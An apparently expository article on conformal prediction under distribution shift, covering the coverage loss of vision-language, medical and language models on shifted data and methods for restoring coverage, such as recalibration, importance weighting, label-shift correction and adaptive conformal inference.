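Newer image classifiers such as CLIP often train on hundreds of millions of captioned images instead of on ImageNet. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* covers 17 large pretrained models, including CLIP, and concludes that APS maintained its coverage in several difficult settings, including shifted data, but produced larger prediction sets. It also reports smaller coverage losses for transformers than for convolutional networks.

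Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested this conclusion on CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. They calibrated on half of the ImageNet validation images, with a 90% coverage target, and averaged the results over ten random splits. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 drawings for each ImageNet label. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, they calibrated only on images of the 200 labels that each dataset contains. The table gives APS coverage.

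| Images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

With APS, CLIP and SigLIP kept their coverage on the drawings and renditions in ImageNet-R, probably because captioned web images include many of them. All three models lost coverage on ImageNet-A, and OpenCLIP lost 25 points. With LAC, coverage was only 77% to 84% on ImageNet-Sketch and 29% to 45% on ImageNet-A. APS is therefore more robust than LAC for these models too, but it doesn't maintain the target coverage under every shift.

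Average coverage on ImageNet-Sketch was 86%, but it varied widely between labels. For each model, 10% to 12% of the labels had coverage below 70%, and the worst labels had none. If every label had a true coverage of 90%, samples of 50 images would almost never show coverage below 70%. The set contained the true label 97% to 99% of the time when a model's top label was right, but only 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong. The average therefore does not show how low coverage is for labels that a model rarely recognises in drawings.

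Sharma and Dutta could not identify these labels in advance. A label's coverage on the sketches had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with its accuracy on the sketches, but below 0.2 with its results on the original photographs. Computing a separate threshold for each label on the photographs did not help either, because the images within each label had changed. Raising CLIP's target coverage to 99.9% lifted the worst label's coverage to only 31%, and the prediction sets averaged 453 labels.

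### Medical images from other hospitals

A medical classifier calibrated at one hospital is usually then used at others. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested the effect of changing hospitals on CAMELYON17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, where the task is to decide whether an image shows a tumour. They trained five networks on images from three of the hospitals and calibrated with APS on 1,000 images, repeating the calibration ten times per network. On new images from the same source, accuracy was 97.6% and coverage met the target.

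Coverage fell below the target on images from the other two hospitals, and also on images from the original hospitals when only the proportions of the two labels changed. Both results are plotted as curves over a range of high targets, so it is easier to see that coverage fell short than by how much.

Their results on HAM10000, a collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, suggest why a change in label frequencies matters. With 500 calibration images, overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for harmless moles and below it for every other category, including melanoma. A clinic that sees fewer moles and more melanomas would therefore get lower overall coverage, even if the images within each category looked the same as before.

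In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) calibrated four frozen image-and-text models on 2,050 images from HAM10000 with a 95% target. With a calibration set of this size, realised coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. They tested the thresholds on ISIC 2019, which has skin images with the same seven labels, and on PAD-UFES-20, which has ordinary clinical photographs with five labels. The next table gives the APS results.

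| Model | ISIC 2019: coverage, set size | ISIC 2019: worst label | PAD-UFES-20: coverage, set size | PAD-UFES-20: worst label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 91.2%, 5.2 | 19.5% | 81.0%, 3.6 | 61.9% |
| PubMedCLIP | 85.0%, 6.1 | 9.3% | 72.2%, 4.3 | 31.4% |
| MedSigLIP | 94.7%, 5.5 | 47.3% | 97.2%, 4.9 | 92.1% |
| CLIP (not medical) | 100%, 7.0 | 100% | 98.4%, 4.9 | 93.9% |

The two models with the highest coverage, CLIP and MedSigLIP, produced sets that were of little use. CLIP reached 100% coverage on ISIC 2019 by returning all seven labels almost every time, and both models returned nearly all five labels on PAD-UFES-20. BiomedCLIP and PubMedCLIP returned somewhat smaller sets and lost between 4 and 23 points of coverage. On unchanged HAM10000 images, BiomedCLIP had 95.7% coverage with 5.2 labels per set. The shift to ISIC 2019 reduced its coverage without changing the size of its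 sets.

Akhtar and Tanveer also held out one hospital in CAMELYON17 and calibrated on others. Coverage on the held-out hospital ranged from 81.2% for PubMedCLIP to 95.5% for MedSigLIP. MedSigLIP classified only 40% of these images correctly, which is worse than random guessing on a test set with equal numbers of both labels. It met the coverage target because its prediction sets contained an average of 1.95 of the two possible labels. Coverage on a two-label task therefore means very little without the share of one-label sets.

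Akhtar and Tanveer computed coverage on ISIC 2019 without the 2,212 of 8,238 test images that show conditions outside the classifier's seven labels. A real clinic would see such conditions, and no prediction set can contain a label that the classifier does not have. If we count all 8,238 images, even sets with all seven labels would cover only 73%.

### Language models on other subjects

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calibrated language models on questions from one subject of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and tested them on another. They used 10,000 questions from 17 subjects, or about 590 per subject, with six options per question, the LAC score and a 90% target. They ran all 272 ordered pairs of subjects on 16 open models, including Llama-2 and Mistral-7B.

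Every model had pairs of subjects with coverage well below 90%, and for several models the median pair was below 90% too. Even without any shift, calibrating and testing on 590 questions each would give measured coverage a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and close to half of all pairs would fall below 90% by chance. A median slightly below 90% could therefore be due to chance, but pairs far below 90% show a real loss of coverage.

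Other pairs reached or exceeded the target, as we should expect, since each pair of subjects appears in both directions. A threshold from an easy subject is too strict for a hard one, so coverage falls. In the reverse direction, the threshold is too lenient, so coverage rises and the sets contain more options than necessary. Lin and colleagues again found low coverage on many pairs when they used APS instead of LAC.

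*C-GRPO* (2026), which describes a training method for language models, includes a test with Qwen2.5-7B. The target coverage was 88%. The calibration questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and the test questions came from harder collections, including graduate-level science questions. Coverage stayed well above the lower limit from the previous section, which is the target minus the total variation distance. This is a weak result because that limit can be far below the target. If the distance were 0.5, the limit would be 38%, and coverage of 60% would exceed it while missing more than three times as many true answers as intended.

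These language models all date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. If the pattern from the image networks also holds for language models, more accurate models would lose less coverage on hard subjects, but neither paper tests this.

### From stress tests to ordinary use

Most of these experiments change every input, but in ordinary use only some inputs change, so the coverage loss is proportionally smaller. If 10% of the photographs that a ResNet-50 receives have level 3 noise and the rest resemble the calibration images, LAC coverage falls only to 86.2%. For ViT-B, the same mixture gives 88.7%. The noisy photographs themselves would still have an error rate of 48% with ResNet-50. A user applying a benchmark result therefore needs to estimate how often such inputs occur, and should treat the result for those inputs as a separate risk.

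ImageNet-A is a poor guide to average use because its collectors chose images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. This choice also penalises ResNet-50 more than other networks, which exaggerates the advantage of newer ones. Misclassification alone does not explain the 3% coverage, because the ImageNet-A images are much harder than the ones ResNet-50 ordinarily misclassifies. On the original images, ResNet-50 was right 76.1% of the time and LAC covered 89.9%, so the sets must have contained the true label for at least 58% of the misclassified images.

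ImageNetV2, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are better guides to routine change, because their collectors tried to match the original data instead of looking for hard cases. The coverage losses on these datasets, 9 points at a 90% target and 14 to 16 at an 80% target, are a reasonable starting estimate for a classifier applied to new data of the same kind. Losses can be larger under other changes that are plausible in practice. For example, PubMedCLIP lost 23 points when the data changed from HAM10000 to clinical photographs.

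Researchers usually calibrate on clean, familiar images and test on harder ones, so coverage falls much more often than it rises in their results. A real change can raise or lower coverage, as the pairs of exam subjects show. None of these studies followed a classifier with a fixed threshold through months of continuous use, so they don't establish how often ordinary changes make the inputs harder.

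## Restoring coverage, and what each repair needs

After a distribution shift, a user can restore coverage by moving the threshold. The right threshold depends on the scores that the true labels receive on the new data. Labeled new examples provide these scores directly, while other repairs rely on an assumption about the shift.

### Recalibrating on new labels

A user can label examples from the new source and recompute the threshold from them. These examples are exchangeable with the inputs the classifier will receive in use, so the original guarantee applies again, regardless of how the distribution changed. The beta law gives the number of labels needed, as it did for the first calibration.

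Recalibration does not improve the network, so the sets may become too large to use. When Siahkali and colleagues recalibrated a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with added noise, blur or fog, the average set at a 90% coverage target contained 145 labels. The user then needs a better model, because no threshold will make the sets both small and reliable.

Recalibration also restores coverage only on average. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) built a five-label problem in which a tenth of the inputs received random labels after the network was trained. Recalibrating with 2,000 new labelled examples gave 90.0% coverage overall, but only 46.5% on hard inputs, where the network's top label had at most a 50% chance of being right. Hard inputs made up about 18% of the data, and coverage on the rest was 99.4%, which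 brought the average up to 90%. With 5,000 new labelled examples, coverage on hard inputs was still only 46.1%.

Their remedy uses some of the new labels to find out where the network fails:

1. Half of the new examples train a second classifier, the audit model, to predict the probability r that the frozen network's top label is right.
2. The method gives the top label the probability r and divides 1 − r among the other labels, according to how often each was the true label when the network made the same wrong prediction.
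3. The other half of the new examples sets an APS threshold on these adjusted probabilities.

The marginal guarantee still holds because the second half was not used to train the audit model. Another version keeps the probabilities unchanged and uses the audit model to sort inputs into two groups, depending on whether r is above 0.7. Each group then gets its own threshold. Each cell of the table gives coverage and average set size with 2,000 new examples.

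| Use of the new labels | All inputs | Hard inputs | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate only | 90.0%, 1.2 | 46.5%, 1.4 | 99.4%, 1.2 |
| Train a new network, then calibrate | 90.1%, 2.3 | 69.7%, 2.7 | 94.5%, 2.2 |
| Audit model adjusts probabilities | 90.2%, 1.8 | 86.8%, 4.0 | 90.9%, 1.3 |
| Audit model selects one of two thresholds | 92.3%, 1.9 | 91.7%, 4.6 | 92.4%, 1.3 |

The sets for hard inputs have to be large. When the true label is random, a set must contain 4.5 of the five labels on average to cover it 90% of the time. The audit model prevents the network from returning one confident label for such inputs, but it cannot make their labels predictable.

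An audit model also needs enough labels. With only 200 new examples, adjusting the probabilities raised coverage of the hard inputs from 45% to 67%, well short of the target.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar result on real images. They tested a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images on a mixture in which 10% of the images had severely reduced contrast. After recalibration, coverage was 90.0% overall, but 44.3% on the images where the network was least reliable and 95.2% where it was most reliable. Adjusting the probabilities raised coverage of the least reliable group to 85.9%, with an average of 8.2 of the ten labels in each set. Over all images, the average set grew from 1.9 labels to 3.7. A user has to decide whether better coverage on a small group of images is worth sets that are about twice as large on average.

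### Weighting the old scores under covariate shift

Without new labels, a user can sometimes make the old calibration set resemble the new data by weighting its examples. Under covariate shift, the weight w(x) is the frequency of input x in use divided by its frequency at calibration. If dusk photographs made up 20% of the calibration source and make up 40% of the photographs in use, each has a weight of 2. Daytime photographs fall from 80% to 60%, so each has a weight of 0.75.

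The weighted threshold for a new input x is the smallest calibration score t that satisfies

(sum of w(X_i) over all i with S_i ≤ t) ≥ (1 − α) · (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)).

If no calibration score satisfies the condition, the set contains every label. With equal weights, the condition gives the usual rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced this threshold in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) and proved that it restores marginal coverage. The standard proof relies on each of the n + 1 scores being equally likely to belong to the new input. Under covariate shift, each score's chance is proportional to its weight, so the proof uses weights instead of ranks.

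In the example with 19 images and a 90% target, suppose the photographs with scores of 0.30, 0.56, 0.80 and 0.93 were taken at dusk. The weights add up to 15 × 0.75 + 4 × 2 = 19.25. For a new dusk photograph, the total including its own weight is 21.25, and the scores up to the threshold must carry at least 90% of that, or 19.125. The scores up to 0.80 carry only 17.25, so the threshold moves to 0.93. A label now needs a softmax probability of at least 0.07 to enter the set, instead of 0.20.

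If dusk photographs rise to 60% of the images in use, each has a weight of 3 and each daytime photograph has a weight of 0.5. The 19 calibration images then have a combined weight of 19.5. A new dusk photograph adds 3, so the calibration images make up 87% of the total of 22.5. This is below 90%, so the prediction set for the new photograph must contain every label. Four dusk images are too few to set a threshold for data that are mostly dusk images.

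In practice the user has to estimate the weights, often by training a classifier to distinguish unlabelled new images from old ones. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an image a 75% probability of being new, that image's estimated weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

Weighting fails if the old and new images do not overlap. For the camera that prints a date in the corner of each photograph, no calibration image resembles a new one, so no weights can turn the old set into a sample of the new data. The same problem arises when every new image is noisy and every old one is clean. Weighting therefore suits changes in how often familiar inputs occur, but it cannot repair most of the coverage losses measured on corrupted images.

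*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that errors in the weights affect coverage only if they are related to the scores. In a simulated regression problem, a simple estimate of the weights implied an input distribution at a total variation distance of 0.02 to 0.06 from the true one, and the resulting error in coverage was at most half a percentage point.

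### Label shift

If only the label frequencies changed, the weight depends on the label instead of the input. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, adapt the weighted threshold to this case. Each calibration example gets the weight of its true label. Because the new input's label is unknown, the method computes a separate threshold for each candidate label y, using w(y) in place of w(x).

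The user can estimate the new label frequencies from unlabelled images, using the mistakes the classifier made on the old data. Suppose it labels 80% of mink photographs as "mink" and 10% of all others. In use, it returns "mink" for 45% of photographs. If m is the true share of minks, then

0.8 × m + 0.1 × (1 − m) = 0.45,

so m = 0.5. If minks made up 20% of the calibration source, their weight is 2.5 and that of all other photographs is 0.625.

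If the minks in the new photographs are also harder to recognise, the classifier returns "mink" less often and the estimate of m is too low. With two labels, the user has to estimate only two error rates, but with 1,000 labels there are a million combinations of true and predicted label, and 50 images per label are too few to estimate their rates well.

### How uneven weights shrink the calibration set

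A weighted calibration set carries less information than its size suggests, because a few examples with large weights determine much of the result. A common measure is the effective sample size,

(w_1 + … + w_n)² / (w_1² + … + w_n²).

The effective size equals n if all weights are equal. In the example where dusk photographs rise from 20% to 60%, 1,000 calibration images include about 200 with a weight of 3 and 800 with a weight of 0.5, so the effective size is about 1,000²/2,000, or 500.

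The loss can be larger if the inputs that the sets miss are also the ones with large weights. Pournaderi derives the variance of realised coverage after one weighted calibration with n examples, which for large n is approximately

(α² · K² + (1 − 2α) · M) / n.

K² is the average squared weight in the calibration source, and M is the share of new inputs that the prediction sets miss, multiplied by the average weight of those missed inputs. In the dusk example, K² is 2. If all missed inputs are dusk photographs, M is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. In that case, 1,000 weighted images are equivalent to about 350 unweighted ones instead of 500.

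Researchers often make a cautious estimate by treating n weighted examples as n/B ordinary ones, where B is the largest weight. This can be far too pessimistic. Pournaderi's main example is a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration source and about 1% of the inputs in use, so its weight is 21. Under the cautious rule, 1,000 examples count as only 48. But with a 95% target, the prediction sets can miss 5% of the inputs, and the subgroup can account for only about a fifth of those. The average weight of the missed inputs is therefore at most 5.2, and 1,000 examples count as at least about 190.

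### Coverage after a single weighted calibration

The guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues holds on average over calibration sets, like the ordinary conformal guarantee. Pournaderi found that the weighted threshold gave coverage below the target for about half of the calibration sets (47% to 60% in most experiments). The experiments were all on regression problems, where the method returns an interval, but the theory also applies to prediction sets for classifiers.

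As with unweighted data, the user can set a coverage target above the level they need. Pournaderi gives a formula for the extra coverage, which depends on the weights, the calibration size and the confidence required. For the dusk example with 1,000 images, the formula raises the target for the weighted threshold from 90% to 94.2%, which ensures at least 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets. Without a shift, the exact binomial rule needs only 91.5%. Some of the difference is due to the shift, and some to the formula, which relies on a general inequality and would give 92.4% even with equal weights.

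An older method from *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Dobriban and colleagues, 2022) keeps each calibration example with probability w/B and discards the rest. The remaining examples are an ordinary sample from the new distribution, so the binomial rule applies to them. In the dusk example, about 333 of the 1,000 images remain, and the rule requires an average coverage of about 93%. This is less than 94.2%, so discarding images gives smaller sets here. However, two people with the same data can get different thresholds, because the discarding is random.

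In Pournaderi's tests, discarding examples gave narrower intervals than weighting when the weights were moderate and spread over much of the new data. When the largest weights belonged to a rare group, weighting gave intervals 1% to 26% narrower.

For a small group, the user can also cap the large weights. In the example with the weight of 21, capping all weights at 1 lowers coverage by at most about one percentage point, because the group's share of the data grew by only one point. Aiming for 96% coverage instead of 95% makes up for this. With 2,000 calibration examples, capped weights gave narrower intervals than full weights. With 20,000, the full weights were usually at least as good.

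### An unknown mix of subgroups

Sometimes the user knows which subgroups exist but not how common each will be. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a second classifier to predict the subgroup of each input, such as the type of scanner that produced an image. If it assigns the probabilities λ_1, …, λ_K to the K subgroups, the threshold is the smallest t for which

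λ_1 · m_1(t)/(n_1 + 1) + … + λ_K · m_K(t)/(n_K + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where n_k is the number of calibration examples from subgroup k and m_k(t) is the number of those that score t or less.

In the earlier example, the old threshold covered 95% of easy images and 45% of hard ones. If the subgroup classifier gives a new image a 40% probability of being hard, the weighted average coverage at the old threshold is 75%, so the threshold has to rise to reach 90%. The new threshold might cover 98% of easy images and 78% of hard ones, since 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 78% = 90%. If the classifier is certain of the subgroup, the method uses that subgroup's own threshold.

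The guarantee depends on the subgroup classifier. The strongest version of the theorem requires it to output the true probabilities. The guarantee still holds if the probabilities are only right on average, at each predicted value, in every mix of subgroups that might occur. If the user averages the predicted probabilities over a batch of new inputs, only the batch average has to be right.

All of these conditions are easiest to meet when the subgroup is obvious from the input. If an image could have come from either of two scanners, its true class probabilities depend on how common each scanner is now, which the user does not know.

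Wang, Bakman and colleagues also propose a version for users who do not know the subgroups. It weights calibration examples by how similar their internal features in the network are to those of the new input, and keeps only the most similar fraction. They support this version with experiments but no proof. In their image and language tests, the methods kept coverage near the target for subgroup mixes where a single threshold was too strict or too lenient.

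### Using the model's own labels

A user can label unlabelled images from the new source with the network and calibrate on the result. Treating each top label as true makes the threshold too strict, because the network then appears to be right on every calibration image. With the score that Siahkali and colleagues use, the resulting prediction sets can never hold more than one label, so coverage cannot exceed the network's accuracy.

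They correct for this by adding random labels where the network is unsure. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is low when one label has almost all the probability and high when many labels share it. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose an entropy cut-off. Below it, an image keeps its top label, and above it the image gets a label drawn at random from all labels.
2. Tune the cut-off on old data with known labels, taking the highest value for which the resulting threshold still reaches the target coverage there.
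3. Label the new images by the same rule and compute the threshold from their scores.

A random label usually has a high nonconformity score, so adding random labels to the calibration set raises the threshold. The more uncertain the network is on the new images, the more random labels are added and the larger the prediction sets become.

Each cell of the table gives coverage and average set size over ten networks on the recollected CIFAR-10 images, with an 80% target. Two rows come from earlier methods that also need no new labels. One multiplies every softmax probability by a factor that grows with the entropy on the new images. The other uses a factor based on how poorly a separate network, trained on the old images, reconstructs the new ones.

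| How the user sets the threshold | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 66.2%, 0.89 | 63.9%, 0.89 |
| Top labels taken as true | 62.5%, 0.80 | 60.5%, 0.81 |
| Probabilities scaled by entropy | 71.3%, 1.01 | 68.3%, 0.99 |
| Top labels mixed with random ones | 91.8%, 2.32 | 87.9%, 2.14 |
| Probabilities scaled by reconstruction error | 97.9%, 3.80 | 96.3%, 3.73 |
| 1,000 true labels from the new source | 80.1%, 1.35 | 79.4%, 1.48 |

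None of the methods without labels came close to 80% coverage. Mixing in random labels overshot the target by 12 points on CIFAR-10.1 and produced sets about 70% larger than those from true labels. The difference comes from where the threshold is set, not from the score. When Siahkali and colleagues adjusted both methods to the same coverage on artificially changed images, the set sizes differed by at most 0.01 labels. The 1,000 true labels help by showing where to set the threshold.

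The theory behind the method relies on two assumptions instead of labels: label frequencies have not changed, and the images within each label have moved only a limited distance. Under these assumptions, coverage can fall short of the target by at most the network's loss on the old data plus a term that grows with that distance. The resulting lower limit on coverage is usually far below 80%, so it does not guarantee the target.

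On images that had changed more, the method's coverage was too low in one case and too high in another. It covered only 52.5% of heavily distorted handwritten digits, where the target was again 80%, compared with 24% for the old threshold. On the corrupted ImageNet images, the method covered 99.2% at a 90% target, with 508 labels per set, 3.5 times as many as recalibration needed.

In most of these tests, the raised threshold admitted every top label, but the sets could still leave out the true label. A user cannot measure how often this happens without labelling some examples, so unlabelled images alone are not enough to tell whether the method has overshot or undershot the target coverage.

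### Enlarging the threshold for the worst case

If a user has no data from the new source but can bound how much the data may change, they can raise the threshold to allow for the worst change within that bound. Coverage falls by at most d, the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions, so calibrating for 1 − α + d on the old data ensures coverage of at least 1 − α on the new data. With d = 0.05 and a 90% target, the threshold for 1,000 calibration examples moves from the 901st smallest score to the 951st. If d is as large as α, every set must contain every label to keep the guarantee.

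A limit on the weights gives a different rule. If no input is more than B times as common as before, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of B, so the user calibrates for an error rate of α/B. The two rules suit different shifts:

| Shift | Distance d | Largest weight B | Coverage to aim for, from d | Coverage to aim for, from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk photographs rise from 20% to 60%, 90% target | 0.40 | 3 | impossible | 96.7% |
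| Rare subgroup rises to about 1%, 95% target | 0.01 | 21 | 96.0% | 99.8% |

If the subgroups are known but their mix is not, the user can compute a threshold for each subgroup and always apply the largest. This maintains coverage for any mix, but it makes prediction sets larger than necessary for the easier subgroups.

Each of these limits is an assumption the user has to justify. If the actual change exceeds the limit, the guarantee no longer holds, and the user cannot detect this from old data.

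### Small deliberate changes to the input

An attacker can make a change to an image that is too small for people to notice but causes the network to give the true label a tiny probability. The limits above are of little use here because they describe whole populations, while the attacker can choose the change separately for each image.

The worst-case idea still works if no permitted change to an image can raise any label's score by more than ε. The user adds ε to the threshold q̂. If the true label scored at or below q̂ on the original image, it scores at or below q̂ + ε on the altered image, so it is in the enlarged set. Coverage of altered images is therefore at least as high as coverage of the originals with the old threshold. With a LAC threshold of 0.80 and ε = 0.10, a label needs a probability of at least 0.10 instead of 0.20 to be included.

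Finding a small ε is difficult because a tiny change in the input can greatly change an ordinary network's output, and the provable limits on that change are often so loose that the prediction sets would contain every label. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by averaging the score over many noisy copies of each image. Averaging limits how much a small change in the image can alter the score, and the limit depends only on the size of the change relative to the noise. If the change is at most half the standard deviation of the noise, a threshold of 0.80 has to rise to at most 0.91.

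This protection requires the network to process many noisy copies of each image. The network is less accurate on these copies, which makes the sets larger even before the user raises the threshold. The average over a finite number of copies is only an estimate, so a strict guarantee needs a further margin.

### Adjusting α as labels arrive

In some applications the true label becomes known soon after each prediction. A program that predicts tomorrow's weather type, for example, can check its answer a day later. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use this feedback to adjust the error rate for which they compute the threshold. If α_t is the setting for prediction t, and err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, then

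α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

The step size γ controls how fast the setting adjusts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and a correct set raises it by 0.0005. The setting is stable when there is one miss for every nine correct sets, which is the target miss rate of 10%.

The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After T predictions, the total change in the setting equals γ times the sum of all the differences α − err_t. But the setting cannot drift far. Once it falls below 0, every set contains all the labels, so there are no more misses and it rises again. Above 1, every set is empty and it falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the average error rate differs from α by at most

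(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

Starting from α_1 = 0.1, the limit is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 predictions and 18 points after 1,000. The 18-point limit is too loose to be useful, though the actual error rate is usually much closer to the target.

The argument makes no assumption about the data, so it holds under any shift, including one designed by an opponent. However, it controls only the long-run error rate. Errors can be common in winter and rare in summer, and there is no guarantee for any single prediction.

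The adjustment also takes time. Suppose a shift raises the error rate from 10% to 25%, and the error rate stays at 2.5 times the setting as the setting changes. The setting has to fall to 0.04 to bring the error rate back to 10%. With γ = 0.005, the expected error rate is still about 15% after 80 predictions and 11% after 240. A larger γ speeds up the adjustment but makes the set sizes fluctuate more, because each miss moves the setting further.

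The feedback has to be representative too. If doctors check only the cases that look suspicious, the method controls the error rate on those cases, and the rate on the rest could be higher or lower.

### Detecting a shift from the errors

A user with a fixed threshold can use the same feedback to detect that misses have become more frequent. But a user who checks the number of misses after every prediction will eventually see a high count by chance, so continuous monitoring needs a test that accounts for repeated checks.

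One such test tracks a value that starts at 1, doubles after every miss, and is multiplied by 0.864 after every correct set. If the error rate is 12%, the value stays almost the same on average, because 0.12 × 2 + 0.88 × 0.864 ≈ 1. For independent predictions with an error rate of at most 12%, the probability that the value ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the user checks it. The test allows for 12% instead of 10% because a threshold from 1,000 calibration examples can have a realised error rate that high without any shift.

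Larger losses of coverage raise an alarm sooner. If the error rate has risen to 25%, the value reaches 100 after about 70 labelled predictions on average. At 19%, the rate for LAC on ImageNetV2, it takes about 360. A shift that lowers coverage by a percentage point or two may never raise an alarm.

If the user is already adjusting α_t, the error rate stays near the target and is no longer a good warning sign. The value of α_t is more informative, since a fall from 0.10 to 0.04 means the old threshold would now miss far more than 10% of the true labels.

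After an alarm, the user can recalibrate, preferably on examples labelled after the alarm. Alarms tend to follow an unlucky run of misses, so the examples that triggered the alarm are harder than the new data as a whole and would set the threshold too high.
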